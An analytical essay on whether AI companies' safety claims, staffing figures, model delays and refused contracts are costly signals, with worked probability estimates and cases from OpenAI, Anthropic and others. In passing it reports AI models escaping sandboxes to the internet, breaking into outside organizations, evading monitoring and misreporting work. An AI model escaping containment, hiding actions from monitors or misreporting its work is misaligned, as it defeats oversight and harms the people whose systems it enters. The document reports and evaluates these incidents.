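Spending that pays for itself is easy to mistake for a signal. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes contrast Spence's signaling theory of schooling with an older one, in which people go to school because it makes them more productive and the higher wage repays the cost. Much safety work at AI companies may fit the older theory better. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer and easier to sell, so a developer that cared only about sales would also pay to make its models reliable.

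People disagree about which theory fits Anthropic. Savine's *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* reports that Amodei told the Dwarkesh podcast in February 2026 that commercial pressure on the company was intense, and that "all this safety stuff we do" made things harder still. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at an independent research group, says in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic is dropping the "veneer of safety" it used to market itself. Amodei's remark is itself cheap talk about a cost, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. Khlaaf's charge that safety was marketing would explain spending that attracted customers, but not any spending that drove them away. Financial accounts that separated these two kinds of spending would help settle the question.

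### Why restraint is harder to prove than resolve

The theory of costly signals in politics grew largely out of the study of threats, whose senders want to look determined. AI companies that promise caution have the opposite aim, more like a country that wants its neighbors to think it harmless. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassuring others is harder than threatening them.

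One reason is that the signal hurts honest senders too. A government that means to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on a threat, because it won't back down. But a peaceful government that cuts its army becomes weaker, including against countries that have promised nothing. Similarly, a careful developer that delays a model loses ground to rivals that don't. Some careful developers will decide that they can't accept that loss (the last row of the first table), so a company's failure to delay is only weak evidence that it is careless.

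Broken assurances also tend to anger people less than broken threats. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less, or not at all, for breaking a promise of restraint. Shareholders may react similarly, since a company that breaks a promise to wait is usually about to release something it can sell.

Yoder also points out that a weak country may cooperate only because it has to, and change its behavior once it is strong. A young AI company similarly needs the goodwill of regulators, customers and recruits, so its good behavior now is little evidence of what it will do as the market leader. Anthropic's revised promise is better than most on this point because it applies while the company is ahead. Patell and Guest add that priorities can change, because new people take over or because the prospect of power alters what the current leaders want, so a signal that was accurate when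 a company sent it may be out of date two years later.

Finally, observers often cannot tell what motivated an act. Yoder's example is China's push for control of the South China Sea, which might be about natural resources, national identity, trade routes or military power, and the United States would care much more about some of these than others. A delayed model may reflect safety concerns, a shortage of chips or disappointing performance, and the developer has a strong incentive to cite safety in any case.

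Yoder does not think reassurance is impossible, and the argument rests on signals that scholars have described, without counting how often each occurs. Companies can also sign contracts that a court will enforce, an option countries mostly lack. Such contracts let an honest company commit itself while giving up little.

### How far an act should move belief

An act rarely separates careful firms from careless ones completely, so the likelihood ratio is more useful than a verdict of "credible" or "not credible". An observer multiplies their prior odds that a firm is careful by this ratio to get the new odds.

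Suppose that 60 percent of careful firms and 20 percent of careless firms would take a certain action. Careful firms are then three times as likely to take it, so an observer who started at even odds should be 75 percent confident that a company that takes it is careful. If 95 percent of careful firms and 90 percent of careless ones would publish a certain slogan, careful firms are only about 1.06 times as likely to publish it, and seeing it should raise the same observer's confidence to about 51 percent.

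A sceptic who began at 20 percent would reach only 43 percent after the same act with a ratio of 3. Two independent acts with that ratio would take an observer from even odds to 90 percent. If one threatened law prompted two acts, the second adds little. Ten independent slogans would move an observer from even odds to about 63 percent, but slogans are rarely independent, because a company that publishes one will publish others. Ten from the same press office are hardly better evidence than one.

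Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies, so they are guesses. If 60 percent of careful firms would perform the act, the observer's confidence that the company is careful falls from 86 to 60 percent as the share of careless firms that would perform it rises from 10 to 40 percent. The act counts in the company's favor throughout that range.

In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic of Anthropic asks its employees to compare how likely the company's record would be if its leaders cared more about winning the race than about existential risk and had to mislead their staff with how likely it would be if the company were truthful. The critic also asks employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. That is good practice, because people can easily find an innocent explanation for each event afterward. But the comparison leaves out the possibility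 that sincere leaders under heavy competitive pressure also drop promises. If they often do, a dropped promise is weaker evidence of deceit than the critic implies.

### Four questions for any claim

An observer can make a rough estimate of the ratio by asking four questions about a company's claim or act:

- Who pays? A test that a government requires or a customer funds says little about the developer's own priorities.
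- Would an indifferent firm pay too? If the act also brings in sales, recruits or a milder law, a firm with no interest in safety might well do the same.
- Can outsiders see it? A company can claim any amount of sacrifice if nobody can check the amount.
- Can the company undo it? Patell and Guest consider building AI systems that refuse certain requests, but warn that anyone with the model's weights can cheaply remove the refusals. The developer always has the weights.

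Around the time of Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the post of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach, a blogger, calls this the costliest signal Amodei could have sent that his concern for safety was real. Amodei personally gave up the leadership of what was then the most valuable AI company. But an ambitious executive with no interest in safety might also have preferred to keep running his own company rather than take over one in turmoil, so the refusal is weaker evidence of his sincerity than the size of the sacrifice suggests. Outsiders know about the offer from press reports and have only his word for his reasons. He cannot take back the refusal, but it does not commit Anthropic to anything.

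## Safety staff and computing power

AI companies are usually short of skilled people and chips, so assigning either to safety research leaves less for building products. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and researchers. Figures for safety staff or safety computing power could therefore be costly signals, but most of those that companies have published lack the context that would make them so.

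The number of people a company has working on safety is hard to interpret without its total headcount. A safety team of 100 would be a fifth of the staff at a company of 500, but less than 2 percent at Anthropic. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus the company later made public.

A pledge to reserve a share of computing power for safety also needs a date, because AI companies grow so fast. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). If Anthropic had set aside a fifth of the 2025 amount for safety and kept that sum fixed, it would have equaled about 5 percent of the 2026 amount.

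A company's figure for its safety staff or computing power is still cheap talk, however exact, if no one outside the company can check it. Outsiders who try to count staff themselves have to guess. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count of people working in the field, relies on guesses about what fraction of each non-technical organization's staff worked on AI safety, and its author told a critic that some of those guesses might be too high.

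### How relabeling defeats the figure

The hardest requirement to meet is a definition of safety work. In a company with 1,000 technical staff, 30 might study how to detect deception in future models, 70 might build filters that stop customers from misusing the current model, and 100 might train it to follow instructions. The company could truthfully say that 3, 10 or 20 percent of its technical staff work on safety, depending on whom it counts. It could raise the figure from 3 to 20 percent by reclassifying staff, without changing anyone's work.

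Relabeling filters as safety work is as easy for a careless company as for a careful one, so it doesn't show which is which. The filters are still useful, and a bank worried about fraud may care about them more than about research on deception. But a company with no interest in safety would build them anyway, to avoid lawsuits and keep customers.

Companies can relabel computing power just as easily. A test of how well a model can break into software measures both a danger and an ability that security firms will pay for, so the company can choose whether to count the test as safety spending.

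Headcounts may also matter less as AI systems take over more of the research. Twenty people directing thousands of AI agents could get more done than 200 people without them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, worry that automation could speed up work on capabilities more than on safety. They propose that companies and third parties track how researchers divide their time, and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. With both measures, outsiders could tell whether a shrinking safety team had lost resources or replaced people with machines.

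### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over those four years.

OpenAI's promise was specific but weaker than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power the company had "secured to date" in July 2023, so if OpenAI's total then grew tenfold, the team's share would shrink to 2 percent. The wording also left unclear whether the team would have a fifth of those chips throughout the four years or a fixed amount of chip time to use at some point. Nobody outside the company could see the allocation.

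In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never kept the promise and that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using 20 percent. Sutskever and Leike had resigned in mid-May, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

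Making the promise revealed little about OpenAI's priorities. The company gave up nothing at the time, nobody could enforce the promise, and it probably helped recruit researchers who were worried about superintelligence, so a company indifferent to safety would gladly have made it too. OpenAI's failure to keep the promise is better evidence, although the reports of it come from anonymous insiders and from a man who left unhappy and joined a competitor. OpenAI could have answered them by publishing how much computing power the team used. Its leaders may well have meant the promise in 2023 and then found that they wanted every chip for products, but their sincerity would not show that safety was a priority.

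OpenAI has since spread its safety work across more teams, which makes it harder to count. In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Mądry, who led its Preparedness team on catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning. By April 2025 his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also left the post and was an intern on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson told the newsletter that OpenAI had put all governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and divided the preparedness work among several teams.

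In October 2026 OpenAI wrote that it invests "significant resources" in monitorability, meaning people's ability to follow a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI cites research and blog posts but gives no amount, though it once gave a percentage.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

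For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute surveyed several developers and asked each to name any teams working mainly on technical safety research, to distinguish safety work on current products from research on future problems, and to estimate the number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. These instructions would have prevented much of the relabeling described above if companies had followed them.

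Five companies returned the survey. OpenAI listed its teams and projects, from interpretability to tests for scheming. Anthropic mentioned its "origin as a safety research lab" and named several teams, and Meta named its own. None of the three said how many people work on safety. Z.ai answered "10+" for a team called the Safety Center, which it said works on immediate product safety, including filters and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules).

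Google DeepMind's cell appears to be blank. This may be a mistake in the table, because an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears under OpenAI's name in the row above. But Google DeepMind gave no number in 2025 either, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and its December *AI Safety Index Report* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
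|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | "Company confidential" | 20 to 30, across three teams | 10+, in one team |
| xAI | Three, plus one on product safety | No answer to this question | Did not return the survey |
| OpenAI | "Multiple teams", no number | Teams named, no number | Teams named, no number |
| Anthropic | Did not return the survey | Teams named, no number | Teams named, no number |
| Google DeepMind | Did not return the survey | No answer to this question | No answer to this question |
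| Meta | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey | Teams named, no number |

DeepSeek returned none of the three surveys, and Alibaba did not return the latest one. The institute does not grade Moonshot AI or MiniMax.

Z.ai's two numbers do not show that it halved its safety staff. In December the company counted its evaluation, safety and post-training teams together. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and much of it is ordinary product work. Asked about the teams' mission and scope, Z.ai wrote "We prefer not to say." In July it counted a single team. The safety staff could have been the same both times, and "10+" has no upper limit.

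Z.ai's leaders talk about catastrophic risk much less than Altman or Amodei, yet Z.ai was the only company to give a number for its safety staff in the last two surveys. One reason may be that the institute scores companies on whether they return the survey, so a company with few other safety documents gains from filling it in. Another may be that small teams are easier to count. xAI, the only other company to give a number, reported four people.

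The bigger companies have more to lose from publishing a number. Any figure from OpenAI would be compared with the 20 percent, and a lower figure the following year would make headlines. Rivals who poach researchers would also like to know the size of each team. The missing numbers show that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives write long essays about risk, would rather not be measured this way. They don't show that the teams are small, because a company with 500 safety researchers would have the same reasons to withhold the number as one with 50.

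Z.ai's figure of ten or more safety staff is weak evidence of its priorities. China's rules on forbidden content mean that even a Chinese company with no interest in safety would need people to build filters. In the summer 2025 survey, Z.ai listed "political" alongside biological, chemical and cyber risks as areas covered by one kind of safety test. Some of its safety staff may therefore work on material that an American company would not call a safety problem. xAI's figure of four was better evidence, because a company trying to impress would have withheld such an embarrassingly low number or found more people to count. In July 2026 the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

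### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic has come closer to publishing a usable figure for computing power. The Indian Express reported that, in a September 2026 blog post, the company said safety received 6 percent of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development during a sample week in July. Safety received 12 percent of the computing power allotted to AI-driven research.

These figures have a denominator and a date, and 6 percent is modest enough that Anthropic is unlikely to have invented it. Readers can now compare it with the "substantial fraction" of effort that Amodei claims for safety, although the two may measure different things. Some safety research needs many people and few chips, so the share of staff working on safety could be well above 6 percent.

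The percentage leaves out the computing power that serves customers, so safety's share of Anthropic's total was smaller. If the July week was typical and half of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, safety research used about $270 million of computing power in those six months. If the whole bill went to research and development, the figure would be about $540 million. But one week is a small sample. Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety, and in July its staff were also dealing with Claude's break-ins at three organizations.

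Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, and it described the returns on that spending as unclear. Zvi, who read the version Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic also said in August 2026 that it was moving about 150 product engineers, nearly 3 percent of its staff, to safety-related work. The timing made the move more costly, because by Zvi's account Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI that quarter. But any company whose model had just broken into other people's systems would have assigned more engineers to the problem, if only to reassure customers. Security engineers also protect the company's own secrets, so a company indifferent to safety would pay for them too. The number of the 150 still doing safety work a year later will be more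 informative.

### Money given to outsiders

Companies also fund safety research elsewhere. Grants have an advantage over internal budgets because someone outside the company can confirm that the money arrived. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute, which will know whether OpenAI paid.

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit side, promised far more. In its survey answers, OpenAI described an initial $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. The foundation would invest at least $1 billion of this within a year of March 2026. OpenAI called AI resilience a core focus but did not say how much of the $1 billion it would get, so the sum cannot yet be treated as a safety budget. The money also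 belongs to the foundation, and spending it takes no chips or researchers away from the next model.

Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, has offered $50 million a year in computing power for British research. That is a lot for the scientists who receive it, but it is only about 0.013 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at its mid-2026 rate, so Nvidia could be giving it for goodwill alone.

Even an enormous gift can also be weak evidence of a company's commitment to safety. The National reported that Anthropic would put 5 percent of its shares into a "public benefit fund" if shareholders approved. At the $2 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing, the stake would be worth $100 billion. The only area named in The National's article is the labor market, with $200 million to study it. The pledge may show that Anthropic worries about public anger over lost jobs, or that its founders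 are generous, but an outsider can't infer from it how many chips the company would divert from building its next model to making that model safer.

### People who leave

Employees can see how a company divides its chips and staff. Some of them give up a great deal to object, whereas an executive can write that safety matters without giving up a job or shares.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He says he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that former staff had already earned, but he did not know that when he refused. Few people would risk so much to make claims they did not believe, though he could still have been mistaken about the company.

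Some departures cost less. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, as did John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work. Researchers of their standing can change employers without losing much money, and afterward they benefit if their new employer looks like the responsible one. They may still be telling the truth, but their resignations are weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's.

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon also quit, in September 2026, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes an Anthropic engineer who quit that month and called for a pause in development. A resignation like this shows that someone close to the work is frightened of the technology. It is less clear evidence about how much Anthropic spends on safety, since someone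 who wants the whole industry to stop would probably leave a careful company too.

David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in late September and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

Days later OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He wrote that managers told him they were firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property,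 according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

People who resign choose to give up their jobs, but these three researchers were fired, so the evidence is OpenAI's decision to fire them. Suppose that a company that gives safety high priority has a 5 percent chance of firing three safety researchers at once in a given year, and a company that gives it low priority has a 15 percent chance. An observer who had thought OpenAI equally likely to be either kind of company should then be only 25 percent confident that it gives safety high priority. But if the researchers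 did what OpenAI alleges, almost any company would have fired them, and the firings should barely change the observer's view. OpenAI has the findings of its investigation and says that it generally keeps employment matters private.

Korbak fears that OpenAI will use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. Outsiders can check whether it announces them and whether the assessors get as much access as METR had.

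Counting departures alone would be unfair to companies that hire people worried about safety. If a company has 200 safety researchers and 5 percent of them resign in protest each year, it has ten protest resignations a year. A company with four safety researchers can have at most four, even if it ignores all of them. Fear also distorts the count. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. If her former colleagues agree with her, fewer of them will object in public, and a year without public objections at OpenAI will be less reassuring than it would have been before October.

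## Delayed releases and refused business

Giving up revenue or a lead over rivals is the strongest candidate for a costly signal that an AI company has. It is harder to fake than a large safety staff, since a company can call almost any engineer a safety engineer. The company can't recover the lost weeks, customers notice that a product is missing, and the sacrifice grows with the company's success.

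Outsiders rarely know when the company would otherwise have launched, though, so they can't easily tell how many weeks it gave up.

### Pricing a delay

If a new model would add *D* dollars to a company's yearly revenue, a delay of *t* weeks forgoes about

*D* × *t*/52.

Delaying a model worth $10 billion a year by two weeks costs $10 billion × 2/52, or about $385 million. *D* includes only what the new model adds, because customers keep paying for the old one. A model that is slightly better than its predecessor therefore has a small *D*, even if its cancellation gets a lot of attention.

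The company loses less profit than revenue because it also saves the cost of running the model. If that cost were 60% of sales, the two weeks would cost the company about $154 million in profit.

The loss of position is harder to estimate and may well be larger. If 2 percent of expected sales of $10 billion a year go to a rival during those two weeks and stay there for two years, the company loses another $400 million. A delay also shortens the company's lead. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead.

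### Claude, ChatGPT and the quarrel on OpenAI's board

Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but did not sell it until March 2023. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held Claude back for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. He also said on a podcast, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race. He believes that the world probably gained a few months and that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI.

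CSET's 2023 report on costly signals included language models as one of its three case studies. It argued that by waiting until another company had a similar product before releasing its own, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. The report was less impressed by OpenAI, which released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a long account of the model's risks and of how OpenAI had tested it. In the report's view, the success of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the card as a signal. ChatGPT ran on an older model that OpenAI's customers were already using, which may be why OpenAI published no comparable testing for it.

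The comparison was a little hard on OpenAI, which finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then spent more than six months testing it.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Altman had emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her, and that the report was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner defended the report as academic work. The New Yorker later reported that Altman had lobbied directors to remove her, and that some of them thought he had misrepresented their views to one another. The board dismissed him on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within five days, and Toner left the board. Altman evidently expected regulators to pay attention to the report's comparison of safety signals, since he called it dangerous.

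How strongly the Claude delay signals Anthropic's commitment to caution depends on what the company expected to lose. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and few people foresaw its success. If Anthropic expected to lose $50 million of business, its decision shows that it would give up that much for caution, even if the lost lead turned out to be worth billions. Some of Anthropic's critics suspect that word of Claude reached OpenAI and hastened ChatGPT's release. If so, the delay did less good than Amodei thinks, but it cost Anthropic just as much.

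### Models held back in 2026

By 2026 the sums were much larger, and both companies were holding models back.

| Company | What it held back | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General sale of Mythos-class models | February | June |
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Announced 18 August | 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
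| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Canceled |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | January at the earliest |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until its filters against misuse improve |

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the best evidence in the table, because the wait was long and no accident forced it. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, selected partners could use the model to strengthen their own defenses. Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had had such models since February and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). If general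 sale would have added $10 billion a year, four months of delay cost about $3.3 billion, less whatever the partners paid.

Other motives could have lengthened the wait. A company short of chips would also rather sell an expensive model to a few partners than to everyone, and outsiders can't rule that out without knowing how much computing power Mythos used. Some of the four months would have gone to ordinary testing in any case.

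Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit models for safety testing 30 days before general release, and that OpenAI reportedly limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Restrictions of this kind, including the government order that suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, are evidence of Washington's priorities, not the companies'.

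### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training in August and September because its models had escaped containment. The August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test models, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI also shifted resources to safety, and wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and stopped its staff from using them. The interruption lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

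Almost any company would pause after such an incident, if only to avoid a repeat in front of regulators. Suppose that 95 percent of careful companies and 70 percent of careless ones would do so. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a company pause should be about 58 percent confident that it is careful. The length of the pause would be more informative, because each further week costs money after press coverage has died down. If the 11-day pause delayed a $10 billion launch by 11 days, it cost about $300 million, but OpenAI may have made up some of the time.

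OpenAI used the pause for safety work. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's makers have since published a record of the flaw, so outsiders can confirm at least that part of OpenAI's account.

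OpenAI was less open about ending the pause. Associated Press coverage by Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so anyone who gave it credit for an ongoing pause during those three weeks was mistaken. Outsiders also did not confirm that OpenAI had met its own condition. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, reported on 22 October that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything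 affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. OpenAI therefore gave up a model it could have sold.

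But GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so OpenAI gave up only the extra revenue the canceled model would have earned. A company that cared only about sales might well have canceled it too, because business customers don't want an agent that misreports its work and uses outside tools without permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which could describe a poor product as easily as a dangerous one. The news came out the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House, but The Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

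ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said in September it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion, so OpenAI could be putting off raising a very large sum. But it could still raise that money later, and two months after the Hugging Face break-in was a poor time to sell shares.

Anthropic and Meta also slowed down after their models had broken into other organizations. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not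 need to slow down. Meta's delay could still be sincere, but his remarks suggest that he regards it as routine quality control.

### Anthropic's delays in November

Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, paused the general release of new frontier models, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him calling the delays to release and internal use "costly". The three delays cost Anthropic money at different times. Pausing releases loses sales immediately, while starting pretraining late loses them months later, when the finished model ships late. Limiting staff use slows research immediately.

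The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October supports Amodei's claim that the company moved the pretraining date. In it, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points this out and accepts that something probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its author objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts.

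That objection may be too strong. According to Johnson, outside evaluators, including METR, now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. They could confirm in January whether pretraining had begun, if their agreements let them check and publish the answer. An extension would also be more informative than the original delay, because Anthropic has named January and the public would know it had missed that date.

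Anthropic's rivals have not waited for it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei writes in his essay that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

The delay hardly affected Anthropic's current products, however. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its listing. Anthropic also used the six weeks partly to protect itself. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company fixed more than 18,000 security issues, replaced outside software with its own and set up restricted computing systems to keep its model weights from being stolen.

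The rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November also had a possible cause unrelated to the essay. MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, and funds that track those indexes had to buy them.

### The charge that danger is an advertisement

Tech Trenches reads the delays as promotion and traces the pattern to 2019. That February OpenAI, where Amodei was leading research, announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The decision drew far more press coverage than a research model usually got. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

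The blog post then lists warnings from 2026 that came shortly before or after a launch or a financing event. In June, three days after filing confidentially for its listing, Anthropic published an essay on AI that builds itself. In September, ten days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. His second essay came out in November, eleven days after the listing. The author admits he cannot prove that anyone timed the warnings deliberately.

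Coincidence could explain a good deal of this. If a company had ten launches or financing events a year, evenly spaced, a warning published on a random day would fall within eleven days of one 63 percent of the time, and three such warnings would all do so about 25 percent of the time. AI companies now launch products so often that almost any essay will be published close to a launch.

How well promotion explains a delay also depends on what the company gave up. OpenAI had no commercial product in early 2019, so withholding GPT-2 cost it almost no revenue, and even a little publicity would have made up for the loss. Anthropic could have sold Mythos. Publicity from announcing a dangerous model comes mostly in the first few weeks, while lost sales grow for as long as the delay lasts, so a company interested only in promotion would announce the danger and start selling soon afterward. Anthropic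 waited about two months after the announcement, and had already held the model for about two months without publicity. Promotion therefore explains the GPT-2 delay better than the Mythos delay.

The delay also seems to have done some good. Amodei says that many companies secured their systems before models with such skills became widely available. However, an unauthorized group had gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced, according to Tech Trenches. The danger was apparently real and has since spread. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model whose weights anyone can download, nearly matches Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, because it wants tighter controls on chip exports to China.

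### Business refused on principle

In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted that the military be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and cut commercial ties, and Anthropic said it would sue (Drew, 2026, *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD*).

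The contract was worth at most $200 million, less than the cost given above for the two-week delay. The label was a greater threat because it could have driven away other companies that work for the Pentagon, and Amodei says that Anthropic's stance could have seriously damaged the company's future. The harm to Anthropic may also have continued after the dispute. A directive of 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some experts consider the directive a response to the dispute.

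A company indifferent to how the military used its models would probably have signed. The refusal also brought Anthropic public sympathy, and its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart within days. Anthropic could hardly have counted on that, so it barely weakens the signal. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said that it contained similar limits. If it did, OpenAI secured the same principle while giving up much less, and politics as well as safety shaped how the Pentagon treated the two companies.

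Critics object that the refusal did not keep Claude out of combat. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used it during strikes on Iran at the end of February, hours after the government had ordered agencies to stop using it. Anthropic had never refused military work in general, though, and had supplied Claude for classified use. Its refusal is good evidence that it would give up business to defend two specific limits, but not that it objects to its models helping to choose targets.

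Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries. In September 2025 one of its executives told the Financial Times that this would cost it the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei says the policy is meant to avoid helping China's military and intelligence services. It also keeps Claude away from Chinese developers who might copy its abilities by training on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Amodei plays down the commercial threat from distillation, but a company indifferent to safety might still find the policy worthwhile. The policy also has support among Washington's China hawks, which benefits Anthropic.

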